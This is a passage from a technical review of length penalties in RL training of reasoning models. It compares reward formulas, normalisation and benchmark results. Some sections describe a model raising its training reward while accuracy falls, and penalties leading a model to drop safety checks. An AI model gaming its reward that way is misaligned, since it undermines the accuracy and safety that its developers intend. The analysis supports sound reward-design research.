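| L1, exact | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.90 | −1.20 | 0% |
| L1, maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| DAPO, published settings | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
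| DAPO, slope from 4,000 to 8,000 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 | −2 | 25% |
| Truncation | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 100% |
| LASER | 1.50 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 25% |

Truncation and the maximum version of L1 give the 6,000-token solution no more credit than a guess. They therefore reward a model for staying within the budget, but not for finishing a correct solution that exceeds it. Under LASER and the Arora and Zanette formula, the long solution still earns much more than a wrong answer, and a shorter correct solution earns slightly more than the long one.

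The formulas also score the two failures differently. Kimi k1.5 and the tighter version of DAPO score the 1,000-token failure clearly higher than the 8,000-token one, so, like the simplest penalty, they can favour giving up early on hard problems. The exact version of L1 scores the short failure higher here only because it is closer to the 4,000-token target, and a wrong answer of exactly that length would have scored higher than either. The remaining formulas do not penalise failures for their length.

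These formulas are safer to copy from the original papers, because later sources have misprinted some of them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues print the maximum version of L1 with the sign of the length difference reversed, which would reward answers for exceeding the target. One version of the documentation for Swift, an open-source training library, starts DAPO's slope at the size of the buffer instead of at the maximum minus the buffer. With DAPO's published settings, a 12,288-token answer would lose half a point when it should lose nothing. Another page of Swift's documentation gives the correct formula.

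### Relative or absolute length

A relative penalty always falls on the longest answer, however short the answers have become. If we divide every length in the example by ten, the right answers have 200 and 600 tokens and the wrong ones 100 and 800, but the targets don't change.

| Formula | Advantage of the shorter right answer, original lengths | Advantage of the shorter right answer, lengths divided by ten |
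|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| L1, exact | 0 | −0.12 |
| L1, maximum | 1 | 0 |
| DAPO, slope from 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.50 | 0 |
| LASER | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the two relative formulas, the pressure to shorten answers is as strong after a tenfold reduction in length as before it. Answers stop getting shorter only when shorter ones are wrong so often that the lost reward outweighs the gain from brevity. Under DAPO and LASER, the pressure ends once an answer is within the length limit, and the exact version of L1 penalizes answers that are shorter than its target.

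An absolute limit is hard to choose because problems differ in how many tokens they need. A limit of 4,000 tokens is generous for school arithmetic and far too low for many olympiad problems. *E1* objects to targets like L1's because the user has to know how hard a problem is before asking for a number of tokens. It proposes that the user set a relative level of effort instead, so that the number of tokens can vary with the problem. A relative penalty in the reward has a similar advantage because it compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, which are longer when the problem is hard.

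If these accounts are right, relative penalties should do most damage on easy problems, where the model can keep shortening for a long time before it fails, and tight absolute limits should do most damage on hard ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared both types on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
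| None (original model) | 83.9% | 5,042 | 28.9% | 15,956 |
| Arora and Zanette formula, α = 0.1 | 77.0% | 1,228 | 29.0% | 6,301 |
| Truncation at 8,192 | 81.8% | 1,795 | 24.8% | 4,465 |
| L1, maximum, 4,096 | 79.7% | 875 | 20.0% | 1,718 |
| LASER, target 4,096 | 83.9% | 1,914 | 31.0% | 5,915 |
| LASER, target 8,192 | 85.6% | 2,736 | 31.5% | 6,589 |

The relative formula lost seven points on the easier benchmark and nothing on the harder one, while truncation lost more on the harder one. The researchers also found that, early in training with the relative formula, accuracy fell while total reward rose, which suggests that the model was increasing its reward by shortening answers in ways that made them less accurate. They found L1 unstable when they allowed rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens, because the possible targets then covered too wide a range for the model to practise each one enough.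 Their own method came out best, as usually happens in such comparisons, and the L1 model wrote far less than the others, so its accuracy can't be fairly compared with theirs. A preference for their own method would less easily explain the contrast between easy and hard problems.

A formula with a fixed token limit stops rewarding shorter answers once they are under the limit, but the trained model's answers can still end up well below it. With a target of 8,192 tokens, LASER cut the average response on MATH-500 from 5,042 tokens to 2,736, although only about 15% of the original model's responses were longer than the target. Part of the drop may come from removing a few very long responses, which can account for much of an average. The model may also have learned to be brief on hard problems and carried that habit over to easy ones. Arora and Zanette's results show that further reinforcement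 learning can shorten these models' answers even without a length penalty.

Yuan and colleagues combine the two approaches. They score each right answer by where its length falls between the shortest and the longest, as in Kimi k1.5, but give the full bonus to every right answer within a fixed distance of the shortest, which was 200 tokens in their logic experiment. If the shortest right answer has 2,000 tokens, one of 2,150 earns the same bonus, while one of 6,000 earns less. Once all the right answers in a group are within 200 tokens of each other, the formula stops favoring shorter ones. The designer does not have to guess in advance how many tokens the problem needs.

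### Savings and accuracy on small open models

In early 2025 Arora and Zanette applied their formula to two DeepSeek models that already produced long reasoning, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Training took only 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems and ran for about 20 hours on four to eight processors. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average token count and accuracy on each benchmark, in order of difficulty.

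| α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626 (92.6%) | 4,044 (93.3%) | 13,173 (55.7%) |
| 0 (no penalty) | 1,346 (93.6%) | 3,340 (92.7%) | 11,725 (53.7%) |
| 0.05 | 943 (92.7%) | 3,259 (92.3%) | 10,768 (56.0%) |
| 0.1 | 813 (91.7%) | 2,824 (92.1%) | 10,893 (51.3%) |
| 0.2 | 249 (88.9%) | 1,978 (88.3%) | 9,209 (53.3%) |
| 0.4 | 106 (82.3%) | 1,719 (83.3%) | 9,832 (51.3%) |

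At α = 0.1 the model used half as many tokens on GSM8K and 30% fewer on MATH-500, and lost about one point of accuracy on each. Arora and Zanette emphasise these results, and in the published version they describe the method as "largely maintaining accuracy". That is true for the weaker penalties, but at α = 0.4 the model lost ten points on both benchmarks, and its GSM8K answers shrank to about 100 tokens.

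Their introduction also reports a 16% saving on AIME with slightly higher accuracy. In the detailed results, AIME accuracy rose only at α = 0.05 and fell by more than four points at α = 0.1. AIME has just 30 questions, which the model answered ten times each, so four points amount to little more than one question. These results therefore cannot show whether the penalty helped or hurt on hard problems.

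The row for α = 0 separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of more training. On MATH-500, training without a penalty removed about 700 of the 1,220 tokens saved at α = 0.1, so the penalty accounts for less than half of the saving. On GSM8K, it accounts for about two thirds. The smaller model's GSM8K answers instead grew from 676 to 1,283 tokens without a penalty, as its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.8%. At α = 0.1, it kept most of that improvement, reaching 83.2%, while using only 688 tokens.

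Arora and Zanette also compared their method with two that need less training compute. Cutting the original 7-billion-parameter model off at 8,000 tokens gave 88.6% accuracy on MATH-500, averaging 3,321 tokens, whereas the model trained at α = 0.2 reached nearly the same accuracy with 1,978. Fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct answers reduced the average to 1,430 tokens, but accuracy fell to 78.2% on MATH-500 and 20.0% on AIME.

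Yuan and colleagues had less success with the formula. They used it throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning and tuned α for each experiment. In one mathematics experiment with α at 0.1, accuracy on MATH-500 was 57.8%, compared with 81.4% for the same training without a penalty. In their logic experiment, average accuracy was 68% with the penalty and 79% without it. Arora and Zanette had trained briefly, on models that could already reason well, and had left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards because it made accuracy drop sharply. Either difference could explain why their results were better, and the formula alone does not determine how much accuracy is lost.

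The 2025 LASER results cover DeepSeek models of three sizes. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a target of 4,096 tokens reduced average response length over four benchmarks by 64%, from 10,177 tokens to 3,636, and accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.7%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, average length fell by 49% and accuracy went from 73.3% to 73.6%. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers tested only a variant that adjusts the target to the difficulty of the problem and penalizes long wrong answers less. It used 38% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

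In the conference version, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to five open models. Their headline result, a gain of 5.3 points on AIME 2024 with 64% fewer tokens, comes from another variant with adjustable targets, not the plain step reward. All these gains are relative to the original models. Without a run that had the same extra training but no length reward, like Arora and Zanette's at α = 0, it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain came from the bonus for short answers. Before this training, the models had also learned to reason by imitating a larger model, without reinforcement learning of their own, so they may have had more unnecessary text to cut than a model already trained with a length penalty.

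## Limiting the penalty so that correctness still comes first

If the penalty for each step is large enough, failing quickly can become the best choice. A standard textbook example shows this with an agent on a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The top right corner is an exit that gives a reward of +1, and the square below it is an exit that gives −1. The agent receives a fixed penalty for every move. It moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side.

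When the penalty per move is 0.04, the agent takes a long way round to avoid passing the bad exit. With a larger penalty, it takes the short route and risks slipping. Once the penalty exceeds about 1.65, it heads for the nearest exit, even if the reward there is −1. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, labels such settings by how bad life is for the agent, from "unpleasant" to "painful".

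The square beside the bad exit determines the threshold. It is one move from the bad exit and two from the good one. If the agent never slipped, the extra move would be worth making whenever the penalty per move was below 2, the difference between the two exits' rewards. Slipping lowers the threshold because an agent aiming for the good exit may need more moves or may slide into the bad exit anyway.

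Fatemi and colleagues warn that a penalty per token can lead a language model to end its response early to avoid the penalty instead of solving the problem. The penalty must be large enough to influence training, but its total over a long response must not outweigh the reward for a correct answer. They doubt that any single value can do this for problems that need very different lengths. Designers therefore cap the total penalty, apply it only to correct answers, or multiply the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting from it.

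### What a cap guarantees

A bounded penalty has a fixed maximum size. The simplest version measures length as a share of the maximum allowed:

reward = correctness − c × (length / maximum length)

The penalty reduces a rollout's reward by at most c. If c is below 1, a right answer of the maximum length still scores 1 − c, which is above zero, while a wrong answer scores at most zero, so every right answer scores above every wrong one. The penalties in DAPO and Kimi k1.5 also keep right answers above wrong ones, if Kimi's unpublished weight is 1.

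This ranking does not protect accuracy. It compares finished rollouts, but a model has to choose how to work before it knows whether it will succeed. Suppose the maximum length is 10,000 tokens and the model can solve a problem in two ways. A short method takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 70% of the time, and a long method takes 8,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time. Their expected rewards are:

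short method: 0.70 − 0.1c

long method: 0.90 − 0.8c

The short method has the higher expected reward when 0.7c exceeds 0.20, or when c is above about 0.29. If c is between 0.29 and 1, every right answer still earns more than every wrong one, but the method that fails three times as often earns more on average.

The condition given earlier for a penalty of 0.3 holds for any c. The longer of two methods has the higher expected reward only if:

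extra chance of success > c × extra length

Here, extra length is again measured as a share of the maximum, so the coefficient c sets how much the chance of a right answer must rise to justify extra tokens. With c at 0.1, the 7,000 extra tokens must raise that chance by at least 7 percentage points. A model that maximises the reward will give up any smaller gain.

Because the extra length can never exceed the maximum length, the condition also guarantees that a model that maximises this reward loses at most c in success rate compared with its most accurate method. A designer who can accept a loss of one percentage point could set c to 0.01. This guarantee assumes that training finds the behaviour with the highest expected reward, but some of the runs below ended up with something worse.

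### What a correct-only penalty prevents

A correct-only penalty leaves failed rollouts at zero, whatever their length:

reward = correctness × (1 − c × length / maximum length)

This changes the two-method example very little. The short method now has an expected reward of 0.70 × (1 − 0.1c), and the long method 0.90 × (1 − 0.8c). The short method's expected reward is higher when c is above about 0.31, instead of 0.29.

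| c | Short, all answers penalised | Long, all answers penalised | Short, correct-only | Long, correct-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

At 0.3 the long method is still slightly ahead under the correct-only rule, by 0.684 to 0.679.

The rule makes much more difference on hard problems. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.3 on all answers gave a quick guess a higher expected reward (−0.01) than full working (−0.10). Under the correct-only rule, full working has the higher expected reward, at 0.14 compared with about 0.02 for the guess.

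The reason is that the correct-only rule compares success rates by their ratio. The longer method wins if:

long success rate / short success rate > (1 − c × short length) / (1 − c × long length)

The right-hand side can never exceed 1 / (1 − c), which is about 1.43 when c is 0.3. On a hard problem, careful work may succeed ten times as often as a guess, which is well above this limit. But if the short method already succeeds 70% of the time, a longer method would have to be right every time to do 1.43 times as well. A model that maximises this reward can lose up to a fraction c of its right answers, mostly on problems where a quick attempt already works fairly often.

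The correct-only rule therefore removes the reward for failing quickly. It does not remove the reward for being slightly less careful.

### Why correct-only rewards resisted collapse

Lee and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, changing only the reward between runs. One reward subtracted a length penalty of up to 0.3 from every rollout. Another gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short and did not adjust for length in wrong ones, which is equivalent to a correct-only penalty with c at about 0.23. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

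| Reward | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8% (5,553) | 76.4% (7,958) | 55.3% (9,579) |
| Correctness only | 88.8% (4,091) | 77.6% (6,277) | 56.2% (7,982) |
| Correct-only bonus, stable run | 84.4% (2,255) | 70.9% (4,149) | 33.2% (4,767) |
| Penalty on every rollout | 68.0% (561) | 40.2% (965) | 32.5% (1,222) |

The penalty on every rollout looked harmless at first. After 400 steps, before the collapse, the model scored 86.8% on MATH-500 and used 41% fewer tokens than the original model.

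Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how each rule treats failed rollouts. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a length penalty on every answer favours shorter failures over longer ones. When all 16 rollouts in a group fail, their rewards differ only by length, so the update just trains the model to fail in fewer tokens. Under a correct-only rule, all 16 earn the same reward and the update has no effect.

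The harder the problem, the more often all 16 rollouts in a group fail. This happens in about 3% of groups if each rollout succeeds 20% of the time, and in about 72% if each succeeds 2% of the time. So if the reward penalises long failures, most of the training signal on the hardest problems comes from comparing the lengths of failed answers.

This explanation fits the comparison in the table, but other evidence is weaker. When Lee and colleagues repeated the correct-only run from a different random start, it collapsed too, scoring 59.6% on MATH-500 with 591 tokens. The run they call stable still lost 22 points on OlympiadBench.

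They also varied the strength of the length term on wrong answers and found that a coefficient of just 0.01 led to collapse. However, the formula they print for these runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, and they assume the opposite in their explanation, so it is unclear which behaviour the experiment rewarded.

By their count, all eight methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others. The eight seem to include GRPO-LEAD, a published method. But its reward, as they print it, gives every wrong answer −1 and varies with length only for right answers. It is effectively a correct-only penalty, and it still ended at 55.8% on MATH-500.

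The collapsed runs got worse even by the reward used to train them. In the correct-only run that failed, MATH-500 accuracy after 400 steps was 87.8%, with an average of 2,778 tokens. Applying the training reward to those averages gives about 1.05 per problem, while the same calculation at the end of the run gives about 0.76. The model lost far more reward through wrong answers than it gained through brevity bonuses, so the formula's weighting of accuracy against length cannot explain the collapse. Lee and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's normalisation, which can magnify small differences in length and so undo the bound.

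*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes a similar failure with the correct-only formula of Arora and Zanette. After 800 steps of training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 was 87.2% with a plain correctness reward, 76.0% with the penalty capped at 0.01, and 60.5% with the cap at 0.2. With the cap at 0.01, a model that maximised the reward should have given up at most 1% of its right answers. Accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 was about 41% in all three cases.

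In one example of what was lost, a model trained with this formula was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees counter-clockwise. It wrote a single line of faulty working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. The researchers also tried the Kimi k1.5 formula, which penalises some failures for their length, and training collapsed.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

The same paper proposes a method called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. It multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer than the others in its group:

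reward = task reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

For mathematics, the researchers set α to 0.33, so a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer gets no reward at any length.

The paper shows in an appendix that when the correctness reward is 1 or 0, multiplying it by a length factor is equivalent to penalizing length only in correct responses. The two methods differ when the reward is a continuous score, as it is for chat. Multiplying then takes more reward from a good response than from a bad one of the same length, and a response that scores near zero gains almost nothing by being short.

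In the paper's comparison, subtracting a length term from the reward degraded the task reward at every strength the researchers tried, because the model mainly learned to write less. When they multiplied the reward by a length term instead, the task reward kept improving. But the subtracted term applied to every response, including poor ones, so the result supports exempting poor responses from the penalty at least as much as it supports multiplication.

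The researchers therefore ran a closer comparison on chat. They subtracted the length term only from responses that scored above a threshold, which is the nearest equivalent of a correct-only rule when responses aren't simply right or wrong. At every threshold they tried, the model did worse than with no length term, and its responses became shorter than before training. With a hard threshold, a response that just passes incurs the penalty, so it can score lower than a slightly worse response that just misses.

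When the penalty multiplies the reward, the designer must still choose its strength, α. The chat runs used an α of 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than in the mathematics runs. At that value, the penalty reduces the reward of an average-length response by only 0.13%. Chat scores within a group probably differ by much less than the gap between 1 and 0 in mathematics, so even a small length penalty can change their order.

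The researchers choose the largest α at which a top-scoring response of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. They do not try to protect every top-scoring response. When nearly all the rollouts in a group are correct, the longest correct ones may fall below the group's average reward. When all of them are correct and their lengths differ, the longest always falls below the average, however small α is.

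In mathematics tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, GR³ scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO. On MATH-500 it scored 94.0% with 1,764 tokens, compared with 92.1% and 5,006 tokens. These are good results for a multiplicative penalty, but GR³ also measures length differently from the formulas that did badly. It divides by the group's average length, whereas Arora and Zanette divide by the spread of lengths, which can become tiny on easy problems.

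Discounting is an older way to multiply. The reward shrinks by a constant factor γ (gamma) for each token:

reward = correctness × γ^length

Fatemi and colleagues prefer discounting to a penalty per token, because a per-token penalty can lead the model to stop early just to avoid further penalties. They warn that discounting makes distant rewards count for less, so a model may fail to learn from a right answer that takes a long time to reach.

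In the two-method example, a small change in γ can change which method has the higher expected reward. With γ at 0.9999, a right answer keeps about 90% of its reward after 1,000 tokens but only 45% after 8,000. The expected reward is then 0.63 for the short method and 0.40 for the long one. The long method has the higher expected reward only if γ is above about 0.99996. Fatemi and colleagues recommend adjusting PPO's λ instead.

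Multiplying the reward by a length factor also works only if a wrong answer earns zero. In their PPO experiments, a wrong answer earned −0.5. If γ is 0.9999, that becomes −0.45 after 1,000 tokens and −0.22 after 8,000, so a model that expects to fail loses less by writing more. Any factor that shrinks with length has this effect on a negative reward.

### How much reward a long right answer keeps

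Even when wrong answers earn nothing, a reward can be too harsh on long correct ones. In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record the shortest correct answer the model has found for each training problem. A correct answer earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than that record, and a reduced reward beyond that limit. A wrong answer earns 0. To test the effect of harshness, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with four values of the reduced reward.

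| Reward for a long right answer | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |

All four versions are bounded and correct-only, and none ranks a wrong answer above a right one. But at 0, a long right answer is worth no more than a wrong one, so a short method that ever succeeds gets a higher average reward, however reliable the long method is. The trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 was about half the original model's.

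At a setting of 0.5, the long method has to succeed more than twice as often as the short one to be worth using. That requirement seems almost as harsh, but accuracy rose slightly. The requirement only limits how much accuracy the reward can justify losing, and accuracy falls only if the model's shorter methods are less reliable. Much of this model's text seems to have been unnecessary. The same setting on the larger Qwen3-8B cut MATH-500 responses from 5,315 tokens to 756, while accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.2%.

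Bian and colleagues chose 0.5 as their default, but on the small model, raising the reduced reward to 0.7 added seven points on AIME 2024 with about 40% more tokens, and it improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. They report no run in which long right answers kept the full reward, so the ablation does not show how much the milder settings reduce accuracy. The ruined model scores highest on their measure of efficiency, accuracy divided by length, at 61.4 compared with 23.3 for the default.

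Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, used a reward that also gives nothing to long right answers, and they got much better results. Their method takes the median length of the right answers in a group. A right answer shorter than the median earns:

reward = the smaller of 1 and cos(π × length / (2 × median)) + 0.8

Every other rollout earns 0. Despite the cosine, the reward is mostly flat below the median length. With 0.8 added, any correct answer shorter than about 87% of the median earns the full 1. The reward then falls to 0.8 just under the median and drops to 0 at the median.

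On Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the correctness reward by the length term cut average length by 46% over five benchmarks in mathematics, code, science and instruction following, with accuracy almost unchanged at 82.8%. On a 122-billion-parameter model, it cut token use by 19% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Adding the length term instead gave 80.8% accuracy on the smaller model. With addition, a long correct answer still gets a reward of 1, and a short one gets up to 2. The harsher multiplied reward therefore did slightly better here, though only by two points.

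The results differ from those of Bian and colleagues partly because Zheng and colleagues stopped very early, choosing the model from step 16. By then, accuracy on AIME 2025 had fallen only from 85.2% to 84.6%, but it fell sharply after step 20 as the model cut reasoning that it needed. Stopping early therefore protected accuracy. The multiplied reward guarantees only that a wrong answer gets no reward, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as "mathematically inoculating the training against reward hacking".

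Their formula can also leave correct answers to hard problems unrewarded. If only one of a group's ten rollouts is right, its length is the median for correct rollouts. Because it is not shorter than the median, it earns 0, like the nine failures, and the model learns nothing from its only success. If three are right and their lengths differ, only the shortest earns a reward. A limit that puts correctness first should at least reward a rare right answer.

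### When the reward has other terms

Many rewards also score format, safety or style. The condition for the two methods extends to each of these terms. Extra tokens are worth writing only if:

weight of the term × improvement in its score > c × extra length

The table applies this to four made-up cases, again with a maximum of 10,000 tokens and a penalty on all answers. The last column gives the value of c above which the model does better by leaving the tokens out.

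| What the extra tokens provide | Weight | Improvement in score | Extra tokens | Highest c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more reliable method | 1 | 20 points | 7,000 | 0.29 |
| A safety check that prevents a harmful answer on 1 prompt in 20 | 0.1 | 5 points | 300 | 0.17 |
| An explanation that the reader can follow | 0.02 | 50 points | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| A tag that marks the final answer | 0.1 | 100 points | 20 | 50 |

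The model would keep the tag at any sensible setting of c because it takes so few tokens. The safety check has the same weight, but the model is much more likely to drop it because it takes more tokens and rarely changes the score. With c at 0.25, the model would keep the reliable method but drop both the safety check and the explanation, and its accuracy would still look fine.

A tighter bound protects those terms but weakens the penalty. With c at 0.05, all four are worth their tokens, but removing 1,000 tokens of repetition raises the reward by only 0.005. In a group with both right and wrong answers, that is 1/200 of the reward gap between them, and chance differences in which rollouts succeed will usually outweigh it.

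Other terms in the reward can also hide the effect of a length penalty. Early in training under Arora and Zanette's formula, total reward rose while accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues, who designed LASER, concluded that the model was exploiting the length term, but that term can hardly explain the rise in reward, because the formula compares the lengths of correct answers with each other. On average, correct answers lose about half of α, however short they all become.

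The reward for format may explain it. Liu and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a response in an invalid format, which probably includes responses that ran out of room before giving an answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 rollouts are right, 10 are wrong and 30 are invalid. Their rewards add up to 25 before any length term. If shorter responses change the counts to 57 right, 38 wrong and 5 invalid, the total rises to 33, although fewer answers are right. A developer who watched only the total, instead of tracking each term separately, would miss this.

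Right answers also have to earn more than wrong ones when every term of the reward is counted. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, valid formatting earned 1, as much as a right answer. In the main text of their paper, the formula for one reward includes the format term only for wrong answers. Taken literally, that formula would give a validly formatted wrong answer 1 and a right answer over its token budget less than 1. Their appendix adds the format term to every formula, which puts right answers back above wrong ones.

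For requirements that a program can check, a designer can extend the correct-only rule by rewarding only responses that pass every check. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens and is always acceptable except that one in 20 is harmful. If a harmful answer loses the whole reward instead of 0.1, the 300-token safety check is worth writing at any c up to about 1.4, compared with 0.17 before. Style has no such pass mark, and in the chat experiment with GR³, penalising length only for responses above a cut-off score did worse than having no length term.

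## How comparison within a group changes the penalty's weight

With a coefficient of 0.01, the length penalty can lower a rollout's reward by at most a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer. But a model trained with GRPO learns from advantages, not directly from rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales each group by a different amount, so the penalty can affect training far more than you would expect from its coefficient, especially on prompts that the model always solves.

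### When every answer is right

Suppose a model solves a problem in all four attempts, and the reward for each attempt subtracts a coefficient times the attempt's length, measured as a share of a 4,000-token maximum.

| Tokens | Reward, coefficient 0.01 | Reward, coefficient 0.5 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9975 | 0.875 | +1.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.9950 | 0.750 | +0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.9925 | 0.625 | −0.45 |
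| 4,000 | 0.9900 | 0.500 | −1.34 |

The coefficient multiplies both the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation, so it cancels:

advantage = −(length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

In a group with two right and two wrong answers and no length penalty, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 2. If all four answers are right and a length penalty spaces their rewards evenly, the gap in advantage between the shortest and longest is 2.68, even when their rewards differ by less than 0.01.

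Arora and Zanette worked out a similar case for their own formula. If all the answers are right and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer has an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, whatever the value of α. They blame this for the rapid shortening and loss of accuracy that led them to leave out the division by the standard deviation. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation, but note that implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the coefficient matters again if the reward differences are as small as that constant.

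*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. If both answers are correct, an answer that is one token shorter than the other gets the same advantage as one that is half as long.

### Mixed groups and groups that fail

The next table gives the gap in advantage between a 1,000-token rollout and a 4,000-token rollout with the same outcome. In the mixed group, these two rollouts are right and the 2,000-token and 3,000-token rollouts are wrong. The penalty applies to every rollout except in the last row.

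| Group | With division, coefficient 0.01 | With division, coefficient 0.5 | No division, coefficient 0.01 | No division, coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 2.68 | 2.68 | 0.0075 | 0.375 |
| Mixed | 0.015 | 0.72 | 0.0075 | 0.375 |
| All wrong | 2.68 | 2.68 | 0.0075 | 0.375 |
| All wrong, correct-only penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a group contains both correct and incorrect attempts, most of the standard deviation in reward comes from correctness, so the length penalty's coefficient works roughly as intended. When every attempt fails, dividing by the standard deviation brings even a tiny penalty to full strength if it applies to all rollouts. Penalizing only correct answers prevents this, but the same problem remains when every attempt is correct.

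Dividing by a group's standard deviation changes how much that group counts compared with others. Within the group, the division scales correctness and length equally, so the trade-off between them stays the same. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a planner for self-driving cars, describes the division as a hidden weight on each group, equal to 1 divided by the group's standard deviation.

For rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. If 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, dividing by the standard deviation doubles every difference in reward, and if 15 are correct, it multiplies the differences by about 4. When all of them are correct, rewards differ only because of length. In the four-rollout example with a coefficient of 0.01, the division multiplies those differences by about 360.

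Before the division, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 0.01 in that all-correct group and 2 in the mixed group. After the division, they add up to 3.6 and 4. The length penalty, which was meant to break ties, now has nearly as much influence as a difference in correctness. Because the same network answers every prompt, a tendency toward short answers learned on easy problems can carry over to hard ones.

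Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Overthinker's DIET*, also find that the division makes a length penalty too weak on problems of medium difficulty and too strong on those that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a related pattern with Arora and Zanette's formula, in which the model cut its reasoning drastically on easy prompts but still reasoned for too long on hard ones. The paper attributes this to the formula comparing each answer with the model's other attempts.

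The coefficient still matters over a whole training run, because many groups are mixed. When Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a penalty of 0.0002 per token led to 4% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length than a penalty of 0.0005. The penalty applied only to text after the model first reached its answer.

### Leaving out the division or changing it

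The most direct remedy is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Arora and Zanette use a similar method, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. The last two columns of the table above show that the coefficient then has the same effect in every group to which the penalty applies.

Leaving out the division seems to do little harm to accuracy when a model trains on correctness. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on grade-school mathematics scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO, compared with 52.6% with the standard method. These runs were too short to be conclusive.

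But the division also amplifies small terms that the designer does want the model to learn. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for valid formatting. The model formatted 76% of its outputs correctly with the division and 0% without it, on average over five runs. The researchers attribute the failure to unstable training. The difference in scale may also have contributed, since the correctness reward ranged over six points and the format reward over one.

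A second option is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If a batch contains only the all-correct group and the mixed group from the example, the shortest correct answer in the all-correct group has an advantage of 0.01 with a coefficient of 0.01, and 0.49 with a coefficient of 0.5. This works less well as the model improves and more groups become all correct. If every group in the batch is all correct, the batch's standard deviation also comes only from length, and the coefficient cancels again.

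Developers can also skip groups whose answers all get the same reward. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Once the reward includes a continuous length penalty, a group of all correct answers no longer has a standard deviation of zero, so the filter has to check correctness instead of total reward to skip it. Chang and colleagues use such a filter. But then the prompts the model always solves, where shortening is probably safest, no longer add any pressure to be brief.

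### Normalising each reward separately

A method called GDPO, for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, standardises correctness and length separately within the group and then adds them:

advantage = standardised correctness + w × standardised length reward

It then normalises the sums over the batch. Chen and colleagues had proposed the first step in 2025 under the name Advantage Weighting. When every answer in a group is correct, the correctness term is zero, and the shortest of the four answers in the example gets 1.34 × w before batch normalisation. The designer's weight, w, now has an effect, provided that it multiplies the standardised length reward. A coefficient inside the length reward would still cancel out during standardisation.

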